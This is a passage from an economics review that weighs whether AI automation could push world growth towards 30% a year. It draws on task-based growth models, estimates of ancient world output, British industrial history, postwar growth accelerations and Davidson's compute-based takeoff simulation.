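Some work that machines can't do may not limit growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. With bottleneck work, output can keep growing only if the amount of that work increases or its value rises without limit. His possible examples include energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that it may include the arts, hospitality and customer support.

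Whether a slow task holds back growth depends on how much of it people will want as they get richer. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as tasks that people may keep doing for decades. Such care would hold back total growth if families spent an ever larger share of their rising incomes on it, but not if they were satisfied with roughly the amount they have now.

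Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The economy then automates all bottleneck work, and output grows as fast as computing power. If AI also does the research, output grows faster still, by about a third if ideas get harder to find at the economy-wide rate that Erdil and Besiroglu use (own calculation). He finds no infinite explosion, which seems to contradict Trammell's reading of the earlier model. The results differ because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, while Aghion and colleagues let a richer economy invest in more machines. If higher output also paid for faster growth in computing power, the feedback would return, so his result is weak evidence against explosive growth.

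Physical work might take far longer to automate than office work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives an example in which an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as an hour of cognitive work. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. The inputs are rough guesses, but the example shows how exponential growth can overcome an enormous difference in computing needs within a century. If some essential physical task were impossible to automate, people would keep doing it, and in Bara's model they would earn a constant share of income.

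Even complete automation would remove only the limit set by the fixed supply of people. An economy run by machines would still need energy and time to build things.

Restrepo also describes two ways the transition could affect workers' wages. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task gradually as it becomes affordable, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms don't exist yet, firms automate each task as soon as there is an algorithm for it. Wages can then drop suddenly for people who have no other tasks to move to.

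### How quickly machines would have to take over

Early forecasts of AI's economic effects were low. According to Jones and Tonetti, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, these rates would raise output by about 1% and 7% (own calculation). Both forecasts predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 and cover only one decade, so they are of little use for judging an economy in which AI can do nearly everything.

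Clancy and Besiroglu debate that more extreme case in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). They ask whether AI that can do most or all human tasks would raise growth to at least ten times its rate over the past century, for at least a decade. Clancy puts the chance at 10–20% and Besiroglu at 65%.

Clancy argues that automation has gone on for a long time without speeding up growth. If machines take over 1% of research tasks a year, the displaced workers can help with the rest, but research also gets about 1% harder, so progress stays steady. He expects a great many small obstacles to keep AI from taking over tasks much faster. Crops need time to grow, experiments need time to run, some jobs leave no data for AI to learn from, and licensing rules protect others. Some work, such as competing advertising campaigns, might absorb a lot of AI without producing much.

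Besiroglu replies that past inventions each automated a small part of production, whereas adding computing power to AI could automate many tasks at once. He thinks researchers could run experiments in parallel, and high prices would attract investment to the tasks that were still slow. He also points out that a bottleneck may only delay explosive growth, since the gains it held back would come quickly once machines could do the task.

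The argument depends heavily on the elasticity, as one of his claims shows. He suggests that if AI did 75% of tasks, ten times as many digital workers might match the effect of doubling all human labour. At an elasticity of 0.5, three times as many would be enough. At 0.3, no number would be enough, because the remaining quarter of tasks would cap output at 1.8 times its starting level. But if the displaced workers all moved into that quarter, the cap would rise to about 7 times (own calculation).

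Both men agree that explosive growth needs either complete automation or much faster automation than in the past. Jones and Tonetti's equations allow a rough estimate of how much faster. When capital's share of income is stable, income per person grows at about

improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − *σ*)

With *σ* at 0.3, growth of 30% a year requires machines to take over about one in six of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly ten times the pace since 1950 (own calculation). Growth could stay this fast for a while without complete automation. Reducing the human share of tasks from 19%, the 2023 estimate, to 3% would raise income per person about fourteenfold. If that took ten years, growth would average 30% a year over the decade, even if machines never took over the last 3% of tasks.

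This supports Besiroglu's view that partial automation could be enough, although Clancy's obstacles are good reasons to doubt it would happen so quickly. The estimate also assumes that everyone who loses a task moves to one that still needs people and becomes fully productive at it, while machines take over another sixth of the remaining tasks each year. If workers couldn't retrain that fast, output would grow more slowly than the formula implies, but they would still lose their old tasks at the same rate.

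## Evidence from estimates of world output over thousands of years

Another way to judge how fast world growth could accelerate is to measure how fast it has accelerated before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Researchers broadly agree that growth accelerated over this long period, but they disagree about whether the growth rate rose continuously as the economy got bigger or stayed roughly constant for long eras and changed quickly between them.

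### How researchers estimate ancient output

Nobody measured world output until recently, so researchers estimate it for earlier periods by multiplying estimated world population by estimated income per person. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts his main series in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. That is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so changes in the output series before then mostly reflect changes in estimated population.

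The population figures are rough too. Authors have repeatedly copied and adjusted each other's numbers, so the fact that their estimates rarely differ by more than 30% is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Roodman takes his margins of error from a database built for climate research, which gives ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

Such errors can obscure slow growth. If the true population in the year 1 was one and a half times the estimate, growth over the next 1,500 years was 0.027 percentage points a year lower than the series implies (own calculation). Farming societies may have grown by less than 0.08% a year, so this error could be more than a third of their growth rate.

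Estimating incomes adds further guesswork. For most dates before 1500, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling between 1300 and 1400, although scholars think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer. The economist Brad De Long, who made the first output series covering a million years, inferred incomes from population growth instead. His estimates show income rising between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall.

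This makes the series a poor guide to whether growth was already accelerating before 1700, but it doesn't cast doubt on the enormous rise in output since then.

### Growth that speeds up with size

The simplest description of the whole series is hyperbolic growth. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently picked as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

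The economist Michael Kremer extended the approach in 1993 with population estimates going back a million years and a theory that more people produce more ideas. His two estimates of *B*, the strength of the feedback, were 1.03 and 1.22, which means doubling the population at least doubled its growth rate.

Roodman applied the idea to output and added randomness. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = *sY*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks

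where *Y* is world output, *s* is a constant and *δ* is a steady drift, such as the loss of old knowledge. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions. They have lasting effects because a shock to output also changes how fast the economy grows afterwards. In one set of twenty simulations starting in 10,000 BCE, output took off before 3000 BCE in one case and had still not done so by 5000 CE in others, according to Roodman's plain-language account for the funder Open Philanthropy, where he worked.

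His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulated path reaches infinity in 2047.

To check whether bad data could explain this result, Roodman shifted the figures down and then up, moving the most uncertain ones furthest. The estimate of *B* changed to 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date moved by only three or four years. But each time he moved every figure in the same direction, so the test provides little information about errors that make one period's figure too high and the next too low. Those errors would distort growth rates most.

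The choice of data matters more. If Roodman uses annual figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, *B* falls to 0.43. If he also starts the series a million years ago, early humans have only about a 2% chance of ever reaching economic takeoff in the fitted model. He prefers to leave out the period before language, partly because ideas may have spread in a completely different way then.

### What the slowdown since 1960 does to the forecast

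Roodman also fitted the model to the data before each date and compared actual output on that date with the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in more than 90% of the simulations. Since 1960, it has ranked progressively lower among them. If the model were right, its rank would vary randomly, without long runs of high or low results. Roodman concludes that the model can't fully accommodate a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

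The recent slowdown also helps explain why 2047 is so close. A hyperbolic curve growing at rate *g* reaches infinity after 1/(*Bg*) years. With *B* at 0.55, a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, 28 years after 2019, must have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate (own calculation). Roodman's equation sets expected growth from the level of output alone, so it treats decades of slow growth as bad luck and projects an immediate return to the curve's growth rate.

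If growth instead starts from today's 3% and rises with the same *B*, it reaches 30% a year in about 55 years, around 2080, and output doubles annually three or four years after that. On Roodman's median path, growth reaches 30% around 2041 (own calculations for both dates). Both paths use the same historical exponent, so most of the difference comes from how one treats the slowdown.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth models suggest. He doesn't expect output to become infinite. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, and output rose sharply and then collapsed.

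### A few eras of constant growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few growth modes, long eras that each have a roughly constant doubling time. His preferred model, in the version of May 2000, has three:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it overtook the previous mode | Power (*a*) for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | – |
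| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 0.094 |

He combines an old mode *X*₁ and a new mode *X*₂ with the formula

*Y* = (*X*₁^*a* + *X*₂^*a*)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two modes' outputs. If *a* is large, the total is close to the output of the larger mode, so the growth rate changes sharply when the new mode overtakes the old one. If *a* is close to zero, the growth rate changes gradually. Hanson suggests that the transition to farming was sharp because farming competed with hunting for land and labour. Farming and industry complemented each other more, because better farming technology freed workers for industry and industrial technology often spread to farming.

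A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11.6% a year, far above today's rate. Hanson explains this gap by arguing that the change to industry is only half complete. But his model implies growth of about 5.7% at the midpoint of that change in 2020 (own calculation), again nearly twice the actual figure. The slowdown is therefore evidence against both readings of history, at least in their simplest forms.

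The evidence for the hunting mode is especially thin. Hanson uses only two population estimates from before 10,000 BCE, and one of them puts half a million people on Earth around 750,000 BCE. Roodman found that the calculation behind that estimate appears to contain a mistake, and that its inputs give 9.65 million, more than twice his estimate for 10,000 BCE. If that figure were correct, population would have fallen over most of the supposed growth era.

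Hanson also fitted a model that adds four modes together, and it describes the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. It splits industry into an earlier mode that doubled every 58 years and a later one that doubles every 15 years.

Hanson then assumed that the next change of mode would speed up growth by the same factor as an earlier one. The preferred model gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the four-mode model gives a range from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the abstract of a later version, he expected a doubling time of days. The preferred model's narrow range is based on only three earlier changes, and one of them, from growing animal brains to a growing human population, isn't a change in economic growth.

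Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-mode model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it estimated that industry would not become dominant until around 2060. Leaving out the later data hardly changed the estimated doubling time, so he considers his growth rates more reliable than his dates.

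### How long the changes between modes took

The length of each change follows from Hanson's table. As with a fast sector inside a slow economy, total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, but here the power *a* multiplies the difference between them. The new mode's weight goes from 10% to 90% in

4.4 / (*a* × difference in continuous growth rates)

years. This gives about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry (own calculation). The "sharp" change to farming therefore took more than five times as long as the "gradual" change to industry, because growth was so much slower. If industry had simply added to farming, with *a* equal to 1, its change would have taken only about 40 years.

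In a later blog post, *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson claims that each change took less than a quarter of the previous doubling time. The change to farming easily fits this claim, since it took 2,400 years, about 1% of the previous doubling time of 224,000 years. But the change to industry took 430 years, almost half of the previous 909. A quarter of 909 years covers only the middle of that change, when industry's weight rises from 24% to 76% (own calculation).

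The post puts the present doubling time of world output at about fifteen years and infers that it could fall to a few weeks within roughly five years. In a more recent passage, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson puts the length of the next transition at roughly a decade.

The previous doubling time may be the wrong basis for this inference, because in Hanson's model how long the change takes depends mainly on the new mode's growth rate and on *a*. The next table starts from 3% growth and uses doubling times from his two models (own calculation).

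| Doubling time of the next mode | Length if the change is like farming's (*a* = 2.4) | Length if the change is like industry's (*a* = 0.094) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 years |
| 1 year | 2.8 years | 70 years |
| 4 years | 13 years | 325 years |

Five years is plausible only for some combinations. In the three-year case, growth rises from 30% to 100% a year in about nine months, which leaves much less time to adapt than it might seem.

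### Whether past accelerations were slow takeoffs

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts used the same kind of data to test whether past growth fit Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, extended to any number of years. Under this definition, if output doubles in *n* years, it should already have doubled in some earlier period of at most 4*n* years. AI Impacts found only two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BCE, but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

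Both exceptions fall around the start of farming, where the records are sparse and the margins of error are about as large as the estimates, so the exceptions are weak evidence that a fast takeoff has ever happened. The 300 years after 1300 came close to being a third exception, but only because output had fallen during the previous two centuries.

By this test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff for the world as a whole, but the next change in Hanson's preferred model would not be. If the economy moved to doubling every 2.3 weeks, with the same *a* as for industry and 3% growth beforehand, output would grow by only about 38% in the four years before its first one-year doubling (own calculation).

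### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the estimates behind the hyperbolic reading, along with several archaeological datasets that economists had apparently not analysed. He found very little support for that reading. For example, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a trend going back to the beginning of farming.

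Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which a barrier to growth disappears or a new feedback loop begins. One reason is that the Industrial Revolution was so local. China had about thirty times Britain's population, yet historians usually think it made negligible technological progress in the same period. *Phase transitions and AGI* notes that within Europe, a theory based on population would have pointed to France or Spain rather than Britain and the Netherlands. Garfinkel adds that farming economies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, which limited production until people learned to use fossil fuels on a large scale.

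Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output, which means a *B* of 1, but growth accelerates without limit for any *B* above zero. Garfinkel had also fitted the equation to population estimates up to 1700, and found that the exponent was between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes Kremer's values, but the older data can't distinguish between constant growth and a weaker acceleration.

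Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as his own results for the nineteenth century suggest, but he knew of no simple theory that derives such episodes from the state of the economy. He also noted that a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the last, would itself approach infinity if it continued. Rejecting the smooth curve therefore does not by itself rule out another acceleration.

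In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but he still favoured continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with three separate modes has more numbers to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the only period with reasonably good data. This is a fair argument against Hanson's exact model, but a weaker one against Garfinkel's looser idea of a transition lasting a few centuries, which could easily produce the same acceleration after 1500.

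The economic historian Anton Howes suggested in the same discussion that the difference may partly be one of scale. Each new technology raises output by a limited amount because, for example, only so many farms can use tractors. When such gains arrive close together, total growth looks smooth. Their effect also depends on the size of the sector they improve. Most of the economy in 1300 was farming, so even a major advance in manufacturing might have barely changed total output.

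### What two or three transitions can show

A tenfold rise in the growth rate would have precedent. Today's rate of 3% is roughly forty times that of Hanson's farming mode, and his estimates imply an even larger rise from hunting to farming. Growth need not stay near 3% just because it has done so for several generations.

But the record gives very little indication of how long the next rise would take. In Hanson's model, the change to farming lasted about 1% of the previous doubling time and the change to industry about 47%. Applying these proportions to today's doubling time of 23 years gives a range of three months to eleven years (own calculation). The 47% figure is also for a change that is still unfinished in the model.

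The record is also a poor guide to when the next transition will come. In Hanson's preferred model, the next growth mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming. He concludes that a transition is overdue, but it could equally be that growth modes don't last for a regular number of doublings. Researchers also can't count how often similar economies stagnated, because they have only one world to study, and nobody would be studying it if growth had never taken off.

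World totals also don't show how fast growth can change in a single country. Industry spread from a few countries to the rest over two centuries, so world growth could have changed slowly even if growth in individual countries changed much faster. National accounts such as Britain's are better evidence of these national changes.

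## Evidence from countries whose growth sped up

National accounts are based on far better records than estimates of ancient world output. In Britain, the first country to industrialise, growth took about eighty years to rise by one and a half percentage points. In some countries that industrialised later, growth rose by several times as much in under a decade, mainly because they adopted technology that richer countries already used, which is called catch-up growth.

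### How British growth estimates fell

In 1962, the economists Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first detailed estimates of British output from 1688 onward. They found that growth picked up in the 1740s and more sharply in the 1780s and 1790s. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, reports that later calculations based on their figures put growth at 1.1% a year for 1761–1800 and 2.7% for 1801–1830. By these figures, the growth rate more than doubled within about 35 years.

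Much of the break came from how Deane and Cole filled gaps in the data. In *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, a review essay on their book, Harley explains that they estimated farming and services, which made up nearly three quarters of their index in 1700, mostly from population. They estimated the larger manufacturing industries from foreign trade. Their index speeds up in the 1740s because population growth did, and in the 1780s because trade growth did. It also conflicts with their own study of textiles, in which output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of all manufacturing more than doubled.

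An older index of industrial output, by the economist Walther Hoffmann, had a different fault. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, point out that it covered only 56% of industry, and that Hoffmann scaled up the industries it included to represent the rest. This roughly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which were growing much faster than the others. If two such industries made up 12% of output and grew by 7% a year while everything else grew by 1%, true growth would be 1.7%, but doubling their weight would raise the estimate to 2.4%.

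Crafts and Harley corrected these problems in a revision published in 1992. Broadberry and van Leeuwen then built an annual series from records of crops, livestock, industrial production and services. The two sets of estimates are similar (all figures are % a year):

| Period | Output, Crafts and Harley | Output, Broadberry and van Leeuwen | Population | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
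| 1760–1780 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the newer estimates, growth in the early nineteenth century is about a percentage point lower than in the older ones, and it continues to accelerate for decades afterwards. Output growth rose by 0.88 percentage points between 1760–1780 and 1801–1830, and faster population growth accounts for 0.81 points of that rise (own calculation). Output per person only began to grow by more than 1% a year after 1830.

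The new estimates also rely partly on assumptions and proxies. Broadberry and van Leeuwen assume that domestic and personal services grew in line with population, and they use the number of new English book titles to measure printing. The table uses long periods because harvests and wars dominate the figures for single years and even single decades.

### Whether there was a break at all

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, tested how precisely the annual figures can date a change in trend. They first used a method that lets the trend vary smoothly, and found no statistically significant difference in trend growth between any two periods. The standard error on the trend growth rate was about 0.8 percentage points for most of the years studied, roughly half of the entire British acceleration.

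Crafts and Mills then assumed that the trend was a series of straight lines, with breaks at dates they chose by eye from the historical narrative. This gives growth per person of 0.84% a year from 1663 to 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03% after that, with much smaller margins of error. But the sudden jump in 1822 is partly a result of assuming straight lines. For total output, they prefer a curved trend, on which growth climbs gradually to 2.27% in 1857 and then declines. Even six centuries of annual data for one country therefore can't settle the argument between Roodman and Garfinkel over whether growth is smooth or episodic.

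The high figure for the late seventeenth century shows that fast growth per person was not new. Broadberry (2022) notes in *British Economic Growth and Development* that output per person grew slightly faster after the Black Death and after the Civil War than in the first half of the nineteenth century, because population was falling and each survivor had more land and capital. He thinks Britain pulled ahead of other countries mainly because its economy shrank less often and less severely. So a country's average growth can rise even if it grows no faster in its good years.

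### Why cotton and steam barely moved the total

Cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, or roughly 7% a year. But a sector that makes up 1% of the economy and grows by 7% adds only 0.07 percentage points to total growth. The great inventions affected a small part of the economy, and steam power took a long time to become useful. Crafts cites an estimate that steam added 0.014 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity between 1760 and 1830. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.2% a year between 1800 and 1830, whereas older estimates put the figure at 1.3%. Its growth rate reached 1.3% between 1856 and 1873, about a century after the conventional start of the Industrial Revolution.

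A fast-growing sector should eventually make up most of the economy, as in the earlier tables on AI output, unless its prices fall too quickly. In Britain, industrial prices fell a lot relative to food prices. Between 1759 and 1841, the output of industry, where most of the new technology was used, grew about 5.6-fold, while total output grew about 3.4-fold (own calculation from Broadberry and van Leeuwen's growth rates). Yet industry's share of the economy at current prices fell from 38.6% to 36.4%, while services' share rose from 35.3% to 41.5%.

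This strongly supports the idea that slow tasks hold back overall growth, although the comparison has limits. In 1841, British industry still relied on people for most of its work, and a growing population pushed up food prices because land was limited. If machines could perform a service, its price would fall too.

Land also helps explain why growth rose. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that English productivity grew by 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the increase in output growth to land becoming less important in production, and less of it to faster productivity growth. As people moved into work that needed little land, population growth reduced output per worker less. Something similar happens in growth models when machines replace human labour, because output is no longer limited by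 an input that is hard to expand.

### Growth accelerations after 1950

Sudden accelerations are much more common in the period since the Second World War. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, searched for them in data on income per person from 106 countries. They compared growth over the eight years ending in a given year with growth over the eight years starting in it, and counted an acceleration if it met three conditions:

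- growth rose by at least 2 percentage points a year;
- growth afterwards was at least 3.5% a year;
- income at the end was higher than at any time before the acceleration.

The last condition excludes simple recoveries, as the definition of explosive growth does. The study found 83 accelerations that started between 1957 and 1992, in 60 of the countries. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points, which left income nearly 40% higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been. A typical country had about a one in four chance of starting an acceleration in any decade.

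The number of growth accelerations depends on the definition and the data. With five-year periods there are 125, and with ten-year periods only 37. Hausmann and colleagues could compare 53 of their cases with World Bank figures, which confirmed 40 of them, though sometimes with different dates. In four of the others, the World Bank figures showed growth falling. Haiti has the largest acceleration in the main list, a rise of 15 percentage points after 1990, but in the World Bank figures its income per person shrank by 5% a year over the same period.

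Economists could not have predicted most of these accelerations from the usual causes. Only 14.5% came with or shortly after a major economic liberalisation, and fewer than one in five liberalisations led to an acceleration. About half of the accelerations came after a change of political regime, but only 14% of regime changes were followed by an acceleration. A statistical model that combined policies, politics and export prices gave the accelerations that did happen an average probability of 10%, compared with a base rate of 6.6%.

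An acceleration driven by AI might be easier to foresee, since people could watch the technology improve. But these models have a poor record, which is a reason not to rely on forecasts of when growth will rise, and not to wait for one before preparing.

Fast growth often didn't last. Of the 69 accelerations with enough later data, 37 were followed by growth above 2% a year over roughly the next decade. Growth fell to between 0 and 2% in another 16, and income per person shrank in the remaining 16. Hausmann and colleagues found that windfalls such as a jump in export prices tended to produce accelerations that faded, whereas economic reform made lasting ones more likely. Pritchett and the economist Lawrence Summers later argued that a return towards average growth is the most reliable pattern in such data, and that forecasters were wrong to assume that China and India would keep growing as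 fast as they had.

### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China

The best-known exceptions are in East Asia. The next table uses eight-year averages of growth in income per person from Hausmann and colleagues, so growth in the fastest single years was higher. The average gain per year, in percentage points, is the rise in growth divided by seven, the number of years between the midpoints of the two periods (own calculation).

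| Country and starting year | Growth before | Growth after | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1958 | 5.8% | 9.0% | 0.5 |
| Taiwan, 1961 | 3.3% | 7.1% | 0.5 |
| South Korea, 1962 | 0.6% | 6.9% | 0.9 |
| China, 1978 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.7 |

The actual change could have been faster than this, because eight-year averages smooth out any jump within them. South Korea's growth rate rose more than tenfold in this comparison, and a rise in world growth from 3% to 30% would be tenfold. But South Korea started from almost no growth, and most of the rise only brought it to a rate other countries had already reached.

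All four countries kept growing by more than 2% a year per person over the following decade, though not steadily. South Korea's growth averaged 4.4% in the eight years before 1984 and 8.0% in the eight years after, and China's rose from 4.2% to 8.0% around 1990. These later rates were the highest eight-year averages for both countries in this data, and they came well after growth first accelerated. Counting from the period before the first acceleration, South Korea took about 29 years to reach its highest average and China took 19, so growth rose by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year in both (own calculation). China's total output grew by an average of 9.5% a year over the four decades that Davidson cites, an exceptionally long run.

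### The American war economy

A government can also raise growth by directing the whole economy towards one purpose, as the US did when it mobilized for the Second World War. According to official statistics, US output grew by about 9% in 1940 and by 17% to 19% in each of the next three years, a total rise of over 60% in those three years. Between 1940 and 1942, the growth rate rose by around five percentage points a year, more than five times as fast as in South Korea.

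The United States could do this partly because about 15% of its workforce was unemployed in 1940 and its factories could switch products. In early 1942, the government stopped civilian car production, and carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft engines. Growth slowed to about 8% in 1944, and output fell after the war as the government cancelled its orders. The growth rates are uncertain because the government was the only buyer of most of the new output and controlled many prices.

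Wartime production shows that a large, technologically advanced economy can move millions of people into new work within two or three years. It is weaker evidence about how long rapid growth can last, because an economy can put its idle workers back to work only once. People also accepted controls on wages, prices and consumption that they might reject in peacetime.

### Frontier growth and catch-up growth

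Among countries at the technological frontier, growth has hardly accelerated since Britain's industrialisation. Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, calculates that US income per person grew by 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. The growth rate therefore rose by less than 0.01 percentage points a year (own calculation), during a period that included electrification, cars, antibiotics and computers. Information technology may have caused one faster rise. Growth in output per hour in private business went from 1.6% a year in the early 1990s to 3.0% in the late 1990s, but was back to 1.7% after 2007.

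The 83 accelerations also include one in the United States, where growth per person rose from 0.9% to 3.9% after 1961. This barely affected the country's long-run trend, so a rise that lasts only about a decade can meet all three conditions.

Britain's total output grew by at most about 2.4% a year when it was the industrial leader in the mid-nineteenth century. Its fastest growth was 3.4% a year, from 1950 to 1973, when it was behind the United States and could copy American methods. France and West Germany started that period further behind, with France's output per hour at 80% of the British level and West Germany's at 70%. Both had overtaken Britain by 1973, according to Crafts.

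Follower countries can grow faster because others have already done the slow work of developing the technology. They can buy machines that work, learn from foreign firms and sell to richer markets. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, so Britain and the United States are the closer comparison for the invention and early use of AI.

Catch-up growth may still be a good guide to a later stage. If AI improved much faster than firms adopted it, every country would be far behind what the technology allowed, and growth would depend on how quickly firms could install it. East Asia's experience would then be encouraging, because it shows that a whole society can absorb new methods fast enough to double income per person in eight to ten years. But South Korean firms could copy factories that already ran well elsewhere, whereas no country would have an economy run mostly by AI to copy.

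### How far the record reaches towards 30%

Economists who discuss explosive growth sometimes point out that no large economy has sustained growth of even 15%. The evidence supports this for periods of eight years but not for shorter ones, because the United States exceeded 15% for three years during the Second World War. The highest figure for a large economy in Hausmann and colleagues' list is Japan's 9.0% a person. Growth per person was faster in some smaller economies, at 11.7% in Botswana after 1969, 12.4% in Romania after 1979 and, in the World Bank data, 13.7% in Gabon after 1969. If Botswana's and Gabon's populations grew by 3% a year, their total output grew by about 15% and 17% respectively.

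Any estimate of how quickly growth could reach 30% is therefore an extrapolation that depends on which pattern continues. Britain's growth rate rose from 0.8% in 1760–1780 to 2.4% in 1830–1870, or about 0.02 percentage points a year. If world growth rose from 3% by the same number of points each year, it would take about 1,350 years to reach 30%. If it rose by the same proportion each year, it would take 170 years. The British figures also fit hyperbolic growth with a feedback strength of almost exactly one, which would take the world from 3% to 30% in 30 years (own calculations).

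British growth stopped accelerating soon after the middle of the nineteenth century, which counts against the hyperbolic reading. But Britain's slow acceleration doesn't show that the next acceleration must also be slow, because feedback adds far more percentage points to growth each year when growth starts at 3% than when it starts below 1%.

On the 30-year path, the growth rate would at first rise by only 0.09 percentage points a year. After about 23 years it would reach 10% and be rising by one point a year, slightly faster than South Korea's did after 1962. It would then take less than seven years to reach 30%, and by the end it would be rising by nine points a year. Workers and governments could draw on East Asia's experience for the first 23 years, but even the American war economy would be a poor guide to the last few years.

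## Simulations of economies in which AI takes over human tasks

Researchers simulate the last few years of a rise to 30% growth because no historical record covers them. Each simulation needs a rule for which tasks AI can do at each point in time. Growth depends on how fast that set of tasks expands and how much the economy invests in machines to do them.

### Davidson's estimate of three years

Davidson built one of the first detailed simulations in 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy. His model ranks AI systems by the "effective compute" it takes to train them, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. Developers can increase effective compute by spending more, buying better chips or improving their algorithms.

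As effective compute rises, AI becomes able to do more tasks. Davidson guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He interpolated between these two points. AI also takes over some of the work of improving chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster as the takeoff proceeds.

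The length of the takeoff depends on the size of this gap and how fast developers cross it. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing a gap of 10,000 takes 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. His median estimate of three years implies about 22-fold growth a year (own calculation). Without AI's help with research, the takeoff in his simulations would have lasted about 2.5 times as long.

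The size of the gap is very uncertain. Human brains are only about three times as big as chimpanzee brains, and making an AI model three times bigger takes roughly ten times as much training compute, which suggests a small gap. But AI does much better at some tasks than others, such as those with plenty of training data or easily checked answers, so it might manage 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson allowed for gaps from tenfold to a billionfold, which would take between nine months and seven years to cross at 22-fold growth a year (own calculation). He gave a 25% chance that the takeoff would last less than a year and a 20% chance that it would last more than ten, and said these probabilities were not robust.

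The three years also refer only to what AI could do. Davidson expected its use to take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of economic tasks, because of deployment delays, opposition from workers and caution about handing over decisions. Even at that pace, machines would take over about 24% of the remaining human tasks each year (own calculation). Jones and Tonetti's equations require about 17% a year for growth of 30%, so a ten-year rollout could still produce explosive growth.

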